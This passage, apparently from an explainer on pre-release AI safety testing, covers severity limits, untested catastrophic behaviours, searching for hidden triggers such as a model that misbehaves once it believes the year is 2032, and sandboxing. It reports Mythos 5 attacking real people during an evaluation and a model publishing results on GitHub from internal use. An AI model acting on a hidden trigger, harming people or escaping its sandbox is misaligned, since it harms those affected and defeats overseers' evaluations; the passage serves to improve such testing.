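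If the figures disagree, the decision to release the model should depend on the catastrophic limit, and the other figures should guide further testing. Averaging them all would let good results on common behaviours offset a failure to rule out a disaster.

Severity classes have weaknesses. An outcome that causes $900 million in damage falls just outside the legal definition, and a developer could be tempted to classify a behaviour as slightly less severe than it is. A second limit on a broader class, such as all outcomes above $10 million, would reduce both problems. The judge must also recognise a catastrophe in a simulated environment where nobody is hurt. A limit applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If a fix requires further training, it may change other behaviours too, and the earlier clean trials become weaker evidence.

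### Catastrophes that nobody has named

No coverage score can show that testers have thought of every catastrophic behaviour. Closed lists leave out behaviours nobody has imagined, and the missing mass includes unnamed behaviours but doesn't measure how severe they are.

Mythos 5's attack on real people happened during an evaluation, and a deployment distribution based on customers' conversations would give that situation a probability of zero. A tester could therefore have perfect probability-weighted and risk-weighted coverage of customer traffic without learning anything about this danger. The model that published its results on GitHub was in internal use, which is also outside customer traffic. A safety decision has to cover testing and internal use if a model can cause harm there.

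Testers can search for some triggers they haven't identified by varying the situation. For the imagined model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032, Hilton suggests randomising the details that an invented news article might get wrong, such as the president's name, so that some combinations might convince the model that it is 2032. A method for estimating rare probabilities from the model's internals could then detect the danger without anyone finding the exact combination, though the tester still has to guess what sort of situation might matter.

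Developers can also limit what a model is able to do, which does not require them to predict its behaviour. After the July incident, UK AISI improved the security, sandboxing and monitoring of its evaluations. Such restrictions can reduce the harm from behaviours that nobody has named. In the invented example, a maximum severity of 1,000,000 gave an upper limit of 52,000 units of unseen harm per interaction. If restrictions on the model's access reliably kept severity below 1,000, the same sample would give a limit of 52 without the tester having to find any new behaviours. That limit is still far too high for a release.
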